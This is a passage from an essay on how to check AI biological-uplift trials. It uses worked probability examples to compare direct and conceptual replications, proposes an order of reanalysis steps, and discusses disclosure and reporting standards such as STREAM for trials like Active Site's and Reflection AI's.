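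If the AI gives no uplift, the first trial finds none 95% of the time. If the AI does give uplift, the probability of a null result is

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 95% = 35.5%

After one null result, the assessor's belief in uplift should therefore fall from 50% to 35.5 / (35.5 + 95), or 27%.

An exact rerun has the same design, so either both trials mask the uplift or neither does. If uplift exists, the probability of two null results is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.95², or 27.8%. If there is no uplift, it is 0.95², or 90.3%. The probability of uplift therefore falls to 27.8 / (27.8 + 90.3), about 24%.

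A new design has an independent 30% chance of masking the uplift. The probability of two null results when uplift exists is then 0.355², or 12.6%, and belief in the uplift falls to about 12%. The same calculation with 36% power in both trials gives the last column.

| Belief that the AI gives uplift | 90% power | 36% power |
|---|---|---|
| Before any trial | 50% | 50% |
| After one null result | 27% | 44% |
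| After a null rerun as well | 24% | 38% |
| After a null result from a new design instead | 12% | 37% |

At 90% power, the direct replication adds almost nothing, while the conceptual replication cuts the remaining belief by more than half. At 36% power, the choice between them hardly matters.

This is because, if the AI really helps, a null result could come from either bad luck or a flawed design. A trial with 90% power rarely misses a real effect by chance, so an assessor who still believes in uplift should mostly suspect the design. In the numbers above, bad luck accounts for 7 of the 35.5 points and the flaw for the other 28.5. A rerun can only rule out bad luck. With 36% power, bad luck is the more likely explanation, but a second trial that small is a poor way to rule it out.

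After a small first trial, the size of the second trial matters more than whether it is a direct or conceptual replication. If the first trial had 36% power and the second has 90%, belief in the effect falls to 26% after a null result from a direct replication and to 22% after a null result from a conceptual one.

The second trial may instead find a significant advantage for AI. With 90% power in both trials, that result would raise belief that AI helps to 62% after a rerun and to 83% after a trial with a new design. The rerun is less convincing because the same design has already failed to show an effect, which makes it more plausible that the positive result is due to chance.

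### When the new design measures the wrong thing

In a conceptual replication, unlike a direct one, the second team may choose a task that has nothing to do with the claim, such as a quiz on laboratory safety. This happens with probability g. An irrelevant task gives a null result 95% of the time, whether or not the AI helps with the work the claim is about.

With 90% power, a null result from the new design lowers belief more than a null result from a rerun if g is below about 72%. With 36% power, g must be below about 13%.

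If the AI does help, a rerun can reveal this only if the original design was sound. After the first null result, the chance that it was sound is 7 / 35.5, or 20%, if the first trial had 90% power, and 61% if it had 36% power. The new design can reveal uplift only if its task is relevant and its design is sound, and the chance of both is (1 − g) × 70%. The new design is the better choice as long as this chance is higher than the rerun's. The two chances are equal when g is 72% for a first trial with 90% power, and when g is 13% for one with 36% power, which gives the limits above.

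The choice between a rerun and a new design depends on the statistical power of the finished trial. The second trial's power affects how much the assessor learns, but not this choice. An assessor who still thinks the AI helps after a null result has reason to doubt the trial's design if the trial was powerful, but hardly any if it was weak.

Active Site's trial had 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which gives a limit of 43%. The case for a new design is therefore stronger if the assessor is worried about a large effect rather than a moderate one. The limits also depend on the invented 30% chance that a design would mask uplift. If that chance were 10%, the limit at 90% power would fall from 72% to 46%.

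No one can measure g, but the second team can lower it by agreeing on the claim with the first team, piloting the task and asking outside experts whether the task is relevant. If the first trial had high statistical power and found no effect, even a fairly careless new design is a better check than a rerun. If a low-powered trial found no effect, a new design is better only when the second team is confident in its task.

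### An order of work

Reanalysis should normally come first. Nuijten, Bakker and colleagues (2018) argue in *Verify original results through reanalysis before replicating* that if a result looks wrong and nobody can reproduce it from its own data, it offers little evidence, so there is less need to replicate it.

If a reanalysis shows that an uplift trial miscounted its successes, nobody should spend $1.9 million copying it. But the failed reanalysis can make a new trial more urgent, because a company may have released a model because of the original result, and somebody still has to find out whether that model helps novices.

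In a talk on checking robustness, Nuijten (2019) divides the work into four steps. The first is to check that the published statistics are consistent with one another, which requires only the paper. She and her colleagues used software to do this for more than 16,000 psychology papers. The second step is to repeat the original analysis on the original data, and the third is to see whether the result survives other reasonable analyses. The last is to recruit new participants. She notes that often the data are unavailable or unusable, or nobody can tell how the original team analysed them.

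Experienced reanalysts may be worth paying for. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the check of 110 articles described earlier, reports that more experienced research teams found the results less robust. Those teams may have been better at spotting weaknesses or may have chosen harsher tests.

Once the records seem sound, the next check depends on the claim at stake.

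| Claim at stake | Next check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| This result is right for these tasks and models | A larger direct replication | The main remaining doubts are chance and local accidents |
| AI does (or doesn't) help novices with this kind of work | A conceptual replication | The choice of task may have produced the result |
| Novices failed for a particular reason, such as poor manual skill | A trial that varies the suspected cause | Neither kind of replication isolates a cause |
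| The result still holds for current models | A trial with current models, and the old ones if possible | The original models may no longer represent the risk |

Timing can change this order. METR writes that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. That might be enough time for a reanalysis, but not for a wet-lab trial. METR also notes that four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. The twice-yearly trials METR proposes would therefore run separately from releases and show whether the quick tests used for each release can be trusted.

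The proposal assumes that a company can undo its decision. If a later trial finds uplift in a model that people reach through the company's servers, the company can tighten the safeguards. It can't do so once people have downloaded the model's weights. When a release is irreversible and the decision depends on a trial, the slow check should come first, even if it delays the release.

### A surprising positive result

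The UK's AI Security Institute has reported much more uplift than Active Site found. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts with AI are almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. The institute also says that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that the models are much more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. These findings come from a report on two years of the institute's research, including internal studies.

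"Almost five times" could be weak or strong evidence that AI helped, depending on the counts. If 1 of 50 people wrote a feasible protocol without AI and 5 of 50 did with it, the ratio would be five but the difference would not be significant (p = 0.20). If the counts were 8 and 40, there would be almost no doubt that AI helped. Reanalysts should therefore first ask the institute what the counts were and whether the figure is a ratio of success rates or of odds, which are easy to confuse. They would also want to know who judged feasibility and whether those judges knew which protocols came from the AI arm.

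If the result survives, a larger rerun should usually come next. Surprising positive results are the most likely to be flukes, because researchers and journalists pay more attention to them than to dull ones. A failed rerun also lowers confidence in the original result more than a failed new design does, as in the earlier example that started from a positive trial. If the rerun succeeds, a new design can then test whether the uplift extends beyond the original task.

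The exception is when critics suspect a specific flaw. If they think the graders favoured AI-written protocols, a rerun with the same grading would waste money. New graders could mark the same protocols without knowing who wrote them, and if that removes the AI-written protocols' advantage, a rerun is unnecessary.

Companies can tighten safeguards before these checks are finished. In its post, METR recommends developing safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because they take months to build and they improve with use. If the positive result turns out to be wrong, the main harm will have been that some legitimate scientists had questions refused, and the company can then loosen the safeguards.

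### A reassuring null

In Reflection AI's trial comparing Beam with Kimi K3, novices planned the reconstruction of a virus, and the organisers marked the plans against a rubric of 14 elements that a workable protocol should contain. The company acknowledges in its report that the study was not statistically significant, included no laboratory work and had a significant outlier. It says that, given the small sample and the outlier, "we can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift".

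A small sample and an outlier are reasons to conclude less, so they can't support that statement. At most, the result is weak evidence that Beam isn't much more helpful than Kimi K3.

A reanalysis would be quick. New graders could mark the plans without knowing which model each person had used, and an analyst could calculate the difference with and without the outlier. The organisers excluded one person who didn't finish, so the analyst should also check whether including that person's partial work would change the result. But even if every mark were correct, the trial would be too small to rule out a worrying difference.

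An exact rerun would be a poor next step because it would probably have little statistical power and would again compare the two models with each other. A new trial with more people and an internet-only arm would test whether the models help more than the internet alone, which is the question a risk assessor cares about. It could begin with written plans, which are cheap, and move to laboratory work if the plans show uplift. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models.

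The choice is closer for Active Site's null result. The trial was larger, but it had only 36% power to detect a moderate effect, so a rerun would be nearly as informative as a new design of the same size. But one of the most likely explanations for the null result is that the tasks were too hard, and an exact rerun would use the same tasks. The most useful next trial would probably be a large one with easier tasks and the three arms suggested earlier: internet only, the 2025 models and current models.

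### Running both kinds at once

Two teams can get a direct and a conceptual replication from one project. Each designs a protocol to test the same claim without seeing the other's. They then exchange protocols, and each team runs both in its own laboratory, assigning its recruits at random to a protocol and an arm. Before anyone starts, each team should approve the other's version of its protocol, so that neither team can reject the result later.

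The project produces four estimates of uplift. These are invented:

| | Team A's protocol | Team B's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Team A's laboratory | 2 points | 14 points |
| Team B's laboratory | 3 points | 15 points |

Here the difference comes from the protocol rather than the laboratory, so the teams can examine how the two designs differ instead of arguing about who is competent. If both protocols had shown little uplift in Team A's laboratory and a lot in Team B's, the teams would look for a difference in recruits, equipment or staff. If one estimate were far from the other three, they would first suspect chance or a mistake in that trial.

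The drawback of this design is the number of participants it requires. If about 30% of people succeed, the project needs roughly 230 people per arm in each of the four trials to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point difference between the protocols. That is more than 1,800 people in total, which is possible for written tasks but probably not for eight weeks of laboratory work. The design also can't reveal a flaw that both protocols share.

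A cheaper version uses one laboratory, whose staff rerun the original tasks with some participants and give the others tasks that an outside team designed. This compares the two sets of tasks under the same conditions, but it can't show whether the laboratory itself affected the results. According to METR's post, most of a trial's costs are fixed, and adding another AI model is straightforward once the participants are there. Adding tasks would cost more than adding a model, because new tasks need their own materials and pilots, but much less than starting a second trial.

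METR's post also mentions a "continuous" trial that keeps recruiting people as new models come out. Its organisers could keep one set of tasks unchanged for years to compare models, and regularly add tasks from other teams. They would also have to keep running the internet arm, because the web and people's experience with AI will change.

### What each check needs to be disclosed

Some details of a biological trial may be too dangerous to publish, and secrecy limits which checks other people can run.

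| Check | What the second team needs | What exists for the Active Site trial |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | Code, results for each participant, chat transcripts, notebooks and instrument files | Public code; SecureBio and RAND analysed transcripts, notebooks and metadata |
| Direct replication | The full protocol, including materials, pass marks, instructions and the exact models | A detailed paper, preregistration and analysis plan |
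| Conceptual replication | The question, and access to the model | The question is in the paper |

The Active Site paper doesn't link to the transcripts or notebooks, but Rodriguez and colleagues needed the notebooks to recode the cloning step.

If a company publishes only its question and its result, outsiders can still run a conceptual replication. A different answer may show that something is wrong, but they will usually need the company's records of the trial to tell whether the cause is its grading, its software or its choice of task.

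Even a secretive company could state its question properly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a one-sentence template for reporting a result, covering the people, the task, the kind of access to AI, the outcome, the comparison, the period, and the estimated change with its confidence interval. A company can usually describe a task broadly enough to fill in the template without revealing anything dangerous, and a second team could design a study from the completed sentence.

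McCaslin and colleagues propose that an independent body see the sensitive details and vouch for them. A government AI institute in that role could also do the reanalysis itself and publish only the counts, such as how many people failed at each step.

It is not clear how much credit a trial should get when the only outsider to check its records is a government institute. The *Principles and Guidelines* describe four levels of transparency: researchers disclose what they did, share the materials, have an independent party verify them, and have others repeat the work. The strength of a causal claim should depend on which level the study has reached. But verification builds on public sharing, so the scheme has no obvious place for a trial checked privately. Such a trial is still more trustworthy than one that no outsider has examined.

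Many of the 28 criteria in STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose, would help with a later check. Developers should state exactly which model version they tested and which safeguards were active, because a team planning a rerun would need to know. They should describe how graders worked and how often they agreed, so that a reanalyst knows where to look. They should also explain which threat the test relates to and which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out, so that a new team can test the same question. Two other criteria concern the developer's own judgement, namely what evidence would have changed its conclusion and how long its staff had to consider the results before release.

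STREAM counts these details only if they appear in the model report itself. It assesses only the quality of reporting, so a company can get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from the spring of 2025, before STREAM existed, with the standard, partly to learn which recommendations developers would find hard to follow.

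The first version of STREAM is for tests of models on their own. McCaslin and colleagues say it isn't sufficient for uplift trials, for which they give only preliminary guidance. A version for uplift trials should also cover at least which records of the participants' work exist and who may see them.

Organisers have to decide which checks to run, and in what order, before the trial begins. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends measuring success at several points in the protocol and giving observations of how people use the AI the same importance as the numerical results. A reanalyst would need those observations to work out why people failed. Participants should agree at the start that an outside team may read their notebooks and conversations with the AI, because some participants will be hard to reach after the trial.
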